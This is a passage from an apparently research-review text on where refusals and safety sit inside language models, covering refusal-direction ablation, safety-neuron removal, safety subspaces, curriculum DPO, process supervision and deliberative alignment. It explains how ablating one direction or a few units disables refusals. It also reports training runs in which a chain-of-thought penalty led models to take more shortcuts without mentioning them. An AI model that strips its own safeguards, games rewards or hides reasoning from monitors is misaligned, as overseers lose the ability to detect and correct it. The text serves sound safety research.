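In an example about which city the Space Needle is in, noise cut the probability of "Seattle" from 92% to 0.1%. If restoring a layer brings the answer back, that layer must carry information about it.

Hase and colleagues then replaced each fact with a false one, using an editing method called ROME on one layer at a time. If tracing showed where to edit, edits should have worked best at the layers with the largest tracing effects. The correlation between tracing effect and editing success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target, and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

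ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last. Evidently, a fact that can be read in one place can be changed in many others. When Hase and colleagues redesigned the editing task to resemble tracing, they did find a relationship between tracing results and editing success, but always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than using the tracing results to choose one.

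### Recognizing harm without refusing

For refusals, the best-known claim of localization comes from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025). At each layer of four chat models, the researchers compared the activity for two ordinary questions with the activity for an ordinary and a malicious one. In the middle of the network, the ordinary question and the malicious one became much less alike. The pretrained versions did not show this gap, which suggests that safety training created it. (One of the four models has no public pretrained version.)

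Li, Yao and colleagues looked for the boundaries of these "safety layers" by strengthening the weights in blocks of layers and counting how often the model refused harmless questions such as "How to kill the process?" Gahyun Baek's slides on the paper list the ranges as layers 6 to 12 in an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, 6 to 14 in a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model, 6 to 11 in a small Gemma model and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. Baek also points out that the dataset had only 721 items and that the researchers didn't test strong jailbreaks.

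A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still comply. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 chat models with 3 and 7 billion weights on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Afterward, the smaller model fulfilled 20% of harmful requests, up from 10%, and the larger one fulfilled 25%, up from 13%.

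The researchers then trained two kinds of probe, which are simple classifiers that read a layer's activity. One distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones, and its accuracy was still 98% after the fine-tuning. The other predicted whether the model would refuse, and after the fine-tuning it did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognize harm but no longer act on it.

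The first half of that conclusion is well supported, but the second is too strong. Both models fulfilled at most a quarter of the harmful requests. The failed probe shows only that a simple classifier could no longer read the decision from the activity, and the models may still have been making one. The pattern of safety falling while reasoning held up was also absent from five runs: two on a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on small Gemma and Ministral models, and one on the 3-billion-weight Qwen model with different mathematics data.

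Activity in a layer can still help identify bad training examples, whether or not that layer causes refusals. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) uses activity in safety-sensitive layers to find training examples that look harmless but would weaken refusals. Removing those examples reduced the damage that fine-tuning did to safety.

### Removing layers, directions and neurons

The clearest evidence that a skill depends on particular layers comes from mathematics. In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) set all the attention and MLP weights to zero in one layer at a time, so that the residual stream passed through that layer almost unchanged. They did this for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and for versions of each model trained with instruction tuning, distillation from a stronger model or reinforcement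 learning.

Even among skills, only some are localized in particular layers. Removing Qwen's layer 23, or Llama's layer 15 or 18, cut accuracy on mathematics problems by 60% to 80% in most versions of the models, though Qwen could still write fluently without layer 23. The same layers were critical before and after every kind of post-training, and for both easy and hard problems. Factual recall had no such critical layers, since removing any single layer typically reduced accuracy by no more than 10% to 30%.

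This stability is consistent with Trott's finding that simple attention heads appear in different places in different training runs, because all the versions of a model that Nepal and colleagues tested came from the same pretrained network. A developer could perhaps find a model's critical layers once and rely on the result after further training, but would have to repeat the search for a newly pretrained model.

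Refusals depend on something even smaller than a layer. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared a model's activity on harmful and harmless instructions. The difference between the two averages gives a direction in the space of possible activity. If r is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the activity at some point in the network, then

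h′ = h − (h · r) r

removes the part of h that lies along r and leaves everything else unchanged. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion weights, removing one direction stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions. Adding the direction made it refuse harmless ones.

Every layer can read from the residual stream and write to it, so many layers may contribute to the same direction, and finding a direction does not locate safety in one part of the network. The result shows that refusals depend on a simple signal that an attacker can block. Coalson and Hong's fail-closed training is meant to repair this weakness. Other researchers have since found several directions that affect refusals, so the single direction may be one weak point in a larger mechanism.

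Skills can also depend on small changes. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a rank-1 part of the weight changes from reinforcement learning recovers the gains in reasoning. So a simple internal structure does not prove that safety training is shallower than capability training.

Researchers have also looked for safety in individual weights and neurons. In 2024, Wei and colleagues identified about 3% of a model's weights as critical for safety. In *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), Li and Kim scored each neuron and input channel by its importance for general ability and for refusing harmful requests, then removed different groups. The table gives their results for Llama 2 7B Chat without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer can put before a conversation.

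| Units removed | Share of units | Attacks that succeed | General score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 18% | 58.3 |
| Important only for safety | 1.3% | 84% | 56.9 |
| Important only for general ability | 13.3% | 48% | 42.7 |
| Important for neither | 14.8% | 19% | 55.5 |

In an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, removing 1.4% of the units raised the success rate from 29% to 93% and lowered the general score from 61.2 to 57.6. The last row of the table is a useful control, because removing more than ten times as many unimportant units hardly affected refusals. The models could lose most of their refusals and keep most of their general ability, but removing units for general ability damaged refusals too, presumably because refusing a request depends on understanding it first.

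### Training a single layer

A part of a model can be essential to a skill without being the only place where training can improve that skill. In *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer*, Jia, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Their main model, π0.5, has 18 layers for images and language and 18 for actions. They used reinforcement learning to train one layer at a time on five simulated tasks that the model could already do 40% to 60% of the time.

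Training one of the later action layers worked about as well as training all the layers. On three tasks with a real robot, both approaches succeeded in all 30 trials per task. Two other robot models gave similar results in simulation.

But several action layers worked about equally well, so the improvement had no single proper location. On one task, the final success rate was between 88% and 95% whichever action layer the team trained, compared with 49% to 93% for the language layers. The improvement also extended beyond the trained layer, because the frozen layers after it received different inputs and their attention shifted. Jia and colleagues also trained separate networks to help choose the robot's actions, but the main model improved even when it ran without them.

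Language models seem less suited to this approach. *When Gradient Importance Lies* (2026) compares gradients, the signals that determine how training changes each weight. Earlier work had found that in supervised fine-tuning, 30% of layers carried more than 80% of the total signal. Under GRPO, the top 30% carried only 35.7%, so the signal was spread almost evenly. Reducing the adapter rank in the layers with the weakest signal, for example from 32 to 20, left the training reward unchanged but lowered test accuracy, so a developer who watched only the reward would have concluded that those layers didn't matter.

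Other experiments find that RL changes some layers more than others. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) finds the largest changes around layer 12, in the middle of a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) finds that RL's gains in vision-language models are in the middle-to-late layers, and that freezing the late layers during RL substantially reduced performance. These experiments didn't train one layer alone, so they can't rule out that doing so would be enough. They suggest that the best layers to train vary with the model and the task.

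*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B on 80 pairs of better and worse answers about helpfulness and harmlessness. It used activation patching, which replaces the base model's activations at one layer with the tuned model's activations on the same text. If the base model then favours the better answer more strongly, those activations must carry some of what the tuned model learned in tuning. The gain was concentrated in the middle layers. A regression that tried to predict the gain from how much tuning had changed each layer's activations gave a nonzero weight only to layer 8, out of 16 layers.

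This is weaker evidence for localization than the title suggests. The weight for layer 8 was negative (−0.18), meaning that larger changes in its activity went with smaller gains, so it is odd to call that layer the source of the improvement. Its activity also depends on the computations of earlier layers. The experiment used patching rather than training, so it can't show whether a developer could have taught the same preferences by changing layer 8 alone.

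The LoRA experiments are a more direct test. Xue and Mirzasoleiman taught refusals almost as well with adapters in 16 middle layers as with adapters throughout the model, although that is still a wide band. Turner's team misaligned a 14-billion-weight model with a single rank-1 adapter, so instilling bad character can take even less. Neither result shows that the behaviour was located in those layers before training. As with the robots, training different layers may be able to produce the same change.

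### Changing refusals and sparing everything else

If a skill has its own part of the network, changing that part should leave other skills intact. Nepal's results partly support this for mathematics, because removing a critical layer damaged mathematics much more than factual recall. Arditi and colleagues report that removing the refusal direction they identified barely affected other capabilities. Li and Kim's removal of safety units also reduced general ability only slightly.

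*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, by Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, challenges the idea that this separation extends to learning. Some defences assume that safety training changes the weights in its own set of directions, a "safety subspace", so that a developer can filter later training through it. The researchers tested the assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 7 billion weights:

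1. They subtracted the weights of the pretrained model from those of the aligned model. The difference is the alignment update.
2. They used singular value decomposition, which ranks the directions in each weight matrix by how much of the update they account for. The top directions are the candidate safety subspace.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the aligned model on 20,000 mathematics problems and another on 4,000 harmful examples, and recorded how each copy's weights changed.
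4. They kept only the part of each change that lay within the candidate subspace, added it back to the aligned model and tested the result.
5. They repeated this with the same number of randomly chosen directions as a control.

If U contains the chosen directions as columns and ΔW is the change from fine-tuning, the new weights are

W_new = W_aligned + UUᵀΔW

For example, if a change is (3, 4) and the subspace contains only the first axis, the projection keeps (3, 0) and discards (0, 4). The squared length falls from 25 to 9, so 36% of the change's "energy" remains.

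The subspace did not capture more of the change from harmful training than of the change from mathematics, as it should have if it were specific to safety. The energy retained grew in proportion to the number of directions and was about the same for useful training, harmful training and the random controls.

However, the top directions had a larger effect on behaviour. The table shows the results of keeping a quarter of the directions. Accuracy is on school mathematics problems, and harmfulness is an AI judge's average rating from 1 (least harmful) to 5.

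| Model | Accuracy: aligned | Top quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness: aligned | Top quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13% | 21% | 16% | 2.80 | 3.29 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 47% | 53% | 50% | 1.55 | 1.80 | 1.66 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 61% | 64% | 63% | 1.47 | 1.71 | 1.55 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74% | 74% | 75% | 1.30 | 1.56 | 1.44 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20% | 24% | 23% | 1.74 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

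Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the top directions strengthen whatever the model is learning, whether useful or harmful. The effect on harmful learning appears in all five models, but the effect on useful learning is clear only in the two smallest. In the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, random directions did slightly better on useful learning. When the researchers kept half of the directions, the top ones had an advantage of only one or two points in mathematics in every model. The results are evidence against a subspace that serves safety alone, but they don't show that the top directions matter equally for useful and harmful learning.

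A second experiment was closer to what a defence would have to do. The researchers fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful examples, then removed the part of the change that lay in the top directions. Harmfulness fell at a similar rate to when they removed random directions, but accuracy in mathematics fell faster, so removing the top directions had no advantage as a safety measure.

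One objection is that the alignment update also includes what the model learned about following instructions and holding a conversation, so its main directions were bound to be general. Ponkshe and colleagues repeated the tests on pretrained models that they had trained only on safe responses, and again found no separate subspace. But that training had not made the models very safe. Llama 2's harmfulness rating fell only from 4.27 to 3.54, compared with 1.74 for the ordinary chat version. Its update may have changed safety too little for the tests to detect a separate subspace. A better test would use a model that had learned to refuse harmful requests reliably and had learned little else.

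Another possibility is that safety has its own directions, but they are mixed with others in a model's ordinary activity. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) argue this geometrically in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. If safety depends on r separate features, the difference between the average activity on safe and unsafe answers is only one direction, so it misses the other r − 1 dimensions, however much data the researcher collects. By the paper's measure, the error is √(r − 1), or 2 for five features.

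Wang, Ma and colleagues instead use a sparse autoencoder, as in LIS, to find the features that differ most between safe and unsafe answers, then initialize a LoRA adapter with those features' directions. On a Gemma model with 9 billion weights, this gave a safety rate of up to 99.6%, 7.4 points better than full fine-tuning. The result shows that the features are a good starting point for training, but not that they are specific to safety, because the theorem assumes that the autoencoder separates them cleanly. The theorem also doesn't directly explain the failed projections, which used many directions taken from weights rather than one average difference in activity.

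### Where the findings really conflict

Finding a refusal direction is compatible with finding no distinct safety subspace, because the two studies asked different questions. Arditi's team asked whether blocking one direction stops refusals. Ponkshe's team asked whether the directions that change or vary most are specific to safety. In one test, they compared the main directions of activity for 5,000 mathematics problems with those for two sets of harmful prompts, and found that the harmful sets sometimes overlapped more with the mathematics than with each other. That comparison could easily miss a refusal direction, because a signal can determine whether a model refuses while making up only a small part of the model's activity.

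Li and Kim's safety units are also compatible with the results of Ponkshe and colleagues. Li and Kim picked units that mattered for safety but not for general ability, while Ponkshe's group took the directions that alignment training had changed most. A model could have a few specialized safety units and still have learned most of its good behaviour through general-purpose directions.

Studies disagree about whether freezing the important parts of a model protects its refusals. Li, Yao and colleagues froze the safety layers during fine-tuning, and the models kept much more of their safety while learning the new task about as well. Li and Kim report that freezing 7.5% of the units was enough. But Wei and colleagues found that their models lost safety during further fine-tuning even when the critical weights stayed frozen, and another study that Ponkshe's team reviews reached the same conclusion.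 The studies froze different amounts of the network and used different training data, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results. Testing all three kinds of freezing on the same models, against the same attacks, would help settle the question.

Freezing can fail even if a developer has found the right part. It preserves the weights but not the inputs they receive, and Jia's robot models showed how much the outputs of frozen layers can change when an earlier layer changes. Zhu's team had a similar problem. They first identified the layers where reasoning training had changed activity more for harmful prompts than for harmless ones. In the 3-billion-weight model, these were layers 20 to 26 of 36, where the change was up to 2.27 times as large for harmful prompts. They then penalized any movement along a safety direction in the affected layers. When the penalty covered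 too few layers, the movement reappeared in others, and the team had to extend the penalty.

When the penalty covered enough layers, it restored safety in both Qwen models and preserved their reasoning scores. This is some of the best evidence that a developer can protect refusals while a model learns something else. It also fits the team's finding that the directions for better reasoning and for refusing are only slightly opposed, with an average similarity of about 0.13 in magnitude, so most of what the models learned about reasoning did not have to disturb refusals. The result conflicts with the pessimistic reading of Ponkshe's results, although the penalty acted on the models' activity rather than on weights, as the failed filter did.

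The studies also differ on where refusals begin. Li, Yao and colleagues saw malicious questions diverge from ordinary ones only in the middle layers. Li and Kim followed each harmful request with the start of either a refusal or a compliant answer and compared the two. In their safety-trained models, the preference for refusing was already strong in the earliest layers. The methods differ enough that both observations may be correct, but a developer would freeze different layers depending on which study they followed.

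### Honesty and other values

Nearly all of this evidence concerns refusals, which are unusually easy to locate. Li and Kim describe refusal as a choice between fulfilling a request and declining it, and a researcher can see immediately which one a model chose. Honesty is harder to identify because an agent can be dishonest in several ways, such as inventing a result, leaving out a failed test or letting a misunderstanding stand. These may not share a direction.

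Some findings bear more directly on values. Nepal and colleagues cite work in which the directions for truthfulness survived post-training. Those directions show that a model can distinguish true statements from false ones, but the model may still produce statements it represents as false. Chaudhury's answer pairs covered helpfulness as well as harmlessness, and the paper leaves honesty and sycophancy to future work. The persona directions in emergent misalignment are better evidence, because adding or removing them changed how models behaved on many subjects. But these directions represent a generally bad character, and blocking them does not show where good judgment is located in a model.

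Separability may even be the wrong goal for values. A developer wants to change refusals without affecting mathematics, but honesty should affect how a model reports its mathematics, for example by leading it to admit that a proof has a gap. If a researcher could delete a model's "honesty" without changing how it summarized data, reported bugs or estimated its own chances of success, the deleted part probably wasn't doing what a developer wants honesty to do.

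## Ordered examples and rewards for reasoning steps

After deciding which weights to train, a developer still has to choose the order of the examples and what to reward. Capability research has produced methods for both. Curriculum learning presents easy examples before hard ones, and in early tests it has helped with refusals. Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning, not just its final answer. It improved models' performance in mathematics, but when training penalized a model for what it wrote in its reasoning, its misconduct became harder to see.

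### Easy refusals before hard ones

Bengio and colleagues introduced curriculum learning to machine learning in 2009, and later work found that it can improve generalization as well as training speed. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* tests the idea on refusals. It is also the source of the staged DPO method whose effects extended further into responses.

In arithmetic, a developer can rank problems by the number of operations. For refusals, the researchers measured how close the model already was to the right response. The model first answered each prompt without any training. A small sentence encoder then turned this answer, the safe response and the unsafe response into lists of numbers, and the score was

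m = cos(answer, safe) − cos(answer, unsafe)

where cos is a measure of similarity with a maximum of 1. If the answer has a similarity of 0.8 to the safe response and 0.3 to the unsafe one, m is 0.5 and the example is easy. If the similarities are 0.3 and 0.7, m is −0.4 and the example is hard.

Training has three stages, starting with the easiest third of the examples. Within a stage, the model draws from a growing pool. After t of the stage's T steps, the share of examples in the pool is

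c(t) = √((1 − c₀²) t/T + c₀²)

When c₀ is 0.01, half of the examples are available after a quarter of the steps, and the harder half is added more slowly. At the end of each stage, the current model replaces the frozen copy that DPO uses for comparison.

The researchers used three chat models with 8 to 9 billion parameters whose safeguards other developers had removed. The table gives the average share of harmful responses on three benchmarks that differ from the training data.

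| Training | Order of examples | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | random | 23.5% |
| Sequential | fixed, easy to hard | 19.3% |
| Curri-DPO | three stages, random within each | 19.1% |
| Sqrt-Competence | one stage with a growing pool | 13.9% |
| Staged-Competence | three stages, each with a growing pool | 9.9% |

The full method also cut the average success rate of five jailbreak attacks from 37.4% to 20.9%. Scores on a general-knowledge test fell by one to three points, and the models still answered almost all the harmless questions in XSTest.

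A fixed easy-to-hard order accounts for only about four points of the improvement. The growing pool accounts for more, but it also changes how often the model sees each example, because the easiest ones remain available throughout a stage. None of the five methods put the hardest examples first or grew the pool in random order, so part of the benefit may come from repetition rather than from ordering by difficulty.

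On held-out pairs from the training data, the models' accuracy at ranking the safe response above the unsafe one rose by only one to three points, so a test on familiar examples would have shown little of the gain. Harmful responses fell by about three quarters both for kinds of harm that were rare in training (from 29.7% to 7.5%) and for common kinds (from 16.5% to 4.4%).

The curriculum's advantage over standard DPO grew with model size in Qwen3 models, from 1.6 percentage points at 1.7 billion weights to 13 at 4 billion and 29 at 8 billion. The curriculum kept harmful responses between 2% and 8% at every size, so the gap widened because standard DPO did worse on larger models. However, these figures come from one run per method at each size, and over three runs in the main experiment, the advantage at 8 billion weights was 24.8 points. The 8-billion-weight model also came from a different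 developer than the two smaller ones, and the developers may have removed the safeguards differently. For jailbreaks, the advantage was about the same at 4 and 8 billion weights.

Cleaning the data may matter as much as ordering it. The researchers started with 92,840 preference pairs from two popular datasets and kept 10,931. In one dataset, 82% of the preferred responses were unsafe, and in the other, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. When they repeated the experiment on a larger but noisier dataset, the Llama model gave harmful responses 72% of the time after standard DPO and 66% after the curriculum, compared with 22% after standard DPO on the cleaned data. For Qwen, the curriculum still greatly reduced the rate on the noisy data, from 58.5% to 23.2%.

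All training used LoRA on only two kinds of attention matrix, although Thinking Machines Lab recommends applying it to every layer. The researchers have not tested full fine-tuning or models with more than 9 billion parameters. Their difficulty score also works better for refusals than for values. A sentence encoder can easily distinguish a refusal from a list of instructions, but two agent reports may read almost the same even if one omits a failed test.

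### Why step rewards looked promising

A model can make two mistakes that cancel out and still get the right answer to a mathematics problem. Outcome supervision, which checks only the answer, rewards that solution in full. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared it with process supervision. People labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and a reward model learned to predict the labels. Its score for a whole solution was the probability that every step was correct:

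score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

A solution with ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct scores about 0.60 when the probabilities are multiplied, so a single doubtful step can give the whole solution a low score.

The process-supervised reward model then picked the best of many solutions to each of 500 test problems, and 78.2% of its choices had the right answer. On recent exam questions in mathematics and science, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on outcomes. The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on smaller models with identical data, and process supervision did better at every amount of data. They attribute this to more precise feedback, since a wrong answer to a hard problem shows only that there is a mistake somewhere in the solution.

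Lightman and colleagues also expected that rewarding each reasoning step would benefit alignment. Outcomes are only a proxy for good conduct, and a model may learn to exploit them. Rewarding each step would directly encourage reasoning that people endorse, and would probably keep it readable. Safety methods often reduce performance, but this one had improved it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) called this a "negative alignment tax". They warned that nobody knew whether the result would hold outside mathematics.

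Another limit of the experiment that matters for alignment is that the reward model only chose among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did not use it to train the model that wrote them. With reinforcement learning, that model could have adapted to the reward, including by over-optimizing it.

### Fewer admissions, more silent shortcuts

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), has since given results from a small training run in which the model could adapt. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the scoring, had accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

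During training, words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought it had improved greatly. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts grew in proportion to the signs of them, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 by the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

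In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty suppressed these mentions in the other run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the rise in shortcuts, because reinforcement learning can produce such a rise without any penalty on reasoning. Google analysed an existing run instead of designing an experiment, so the exact figures may not apply to other models.

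Developers can make this mistake without noticing. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function, and that the same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Exposure alone doesn't show that training hid anything, since that depends on what the reward favoured. Anthropic judged that the errors it had found in developing Mythos Preview posed no significant safety risk at that level of capability, but said the same standard of rigor would not be enough for more capable models.

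Readable reasoning is valuable because it can reveal a problem before the model acts. In July 2025, around forty researchers from several AI companies and other organisations asked developers to consider how easily people can monitor a model's reasoning when deciding whether to train or release it (TNW, 2026).

### A step in a proof and a stated intention

A correct step in mathematics is part of the solution, so if a model replaces a false equation with a true one and continues from there, the rest of the calculation changes too. Removing a stated intention doesn't necessarily change what the model does, because it can delete the sentence "I'll take the shortcut" and still take the shortcut.

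To see why training might favour the deletion, suppose a coding model earns 1 point if its program passes the tests and loses half a point if its reasoning mentions a shortcut. Suppose also that an honest attempt passes 40% of the time, while a shortcut always passes.

| Behaviour | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.4 |
| Shortcut, mentioned | 0.5 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1.0 |

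The penalty reduces the reward for taking the shortcut openly, but taking it silently is still rewarded most. Doubling the penalty would make honest work more rewarding than an open shortcut, but still less rewarding than a silent one. Better tests would help more, because they would lower the reward for the shortcut itself.

A person can also check a mathematical step by reading it, whereas reading a stated intention doesn't show whether it is sincere. But models sometimes reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, so even in mathematics the written steps don't always determine the result. Google's run undermines the hope that supervising a model's reasoning would also improve its conduct. It doesn't refute process supervision in general, because it penalized signs of misconduct instead of rewarding good steps.

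### Teaching a model to reason about rules

Training on reasoning can improve refusals when the reasoning helps the model decide what to do. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method of this kind, which the company used for o1 and its other early reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. Give it prompts together with the relevant safety rules, and collect its reasoning and answers.
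3. Filter the results with a reward model that has access to the rules.
4. Remove the rules from the prompts and use SFT to train the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules unaided.
5. Continue with reinforcement learning, using the same reward model.

In one published example, a user hides a request for untraceable payment methods in a simple cipher. The model decodes the message, works out which rule applies and refuses. The reasoning helps produce the refusal, as a step in a calculation helps produce the answer. The SFT examples also pair the reasoning with the conduct that should follow from it, whereas a penalty on certain words gives the model no example of what to do instead.

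OpenAI reports that o1 resisted more jailbreaks than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that its safety training generalized well to unfamiliar safety tests. o1 also did better overall than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. But these models differed in much more than their safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from that training.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, used several reasoning models as teachers for six chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The students learned to reason about safety, but they still gave some unsafe answers even after reasoning this way. A larger or safer teacher did not reliably produce a safer student. A very small teacher badly damaged the student's other skills. The 14-billion-weight student lost about half of its general performance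 when its teacher had 1.5 billion weights.

The students were often inconsistent. On many prompts that a student had failed, more than half of eight new attempts were safe. When a student answered unsafely, its internal activity was also closer to that of the original chat model, which suggests that the old behaviour remained despite the new reasoning.

Pathmanathan and Huang used this pattern to choose the answer least like the original model from a set of eight. Across three benchmarks, this reduced the success rate of attacks by a relative 28% to 35% on average, and it still helped after reinforcement learning. They describe the loss of performance as minimal, but performance fell by about 8% on school mathematics and 11% on general knowledge. All the students were trained with LoRA, so full fine-tuning might have replaced more of the old behaviour.

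These tests concern refusals. The best evidence on behavior more closely tied to values comes from the model spec midtraining experiments, where fine-tuning on written reasoning alone reduced agents' misconduct much more in one Qwen model than in the other.
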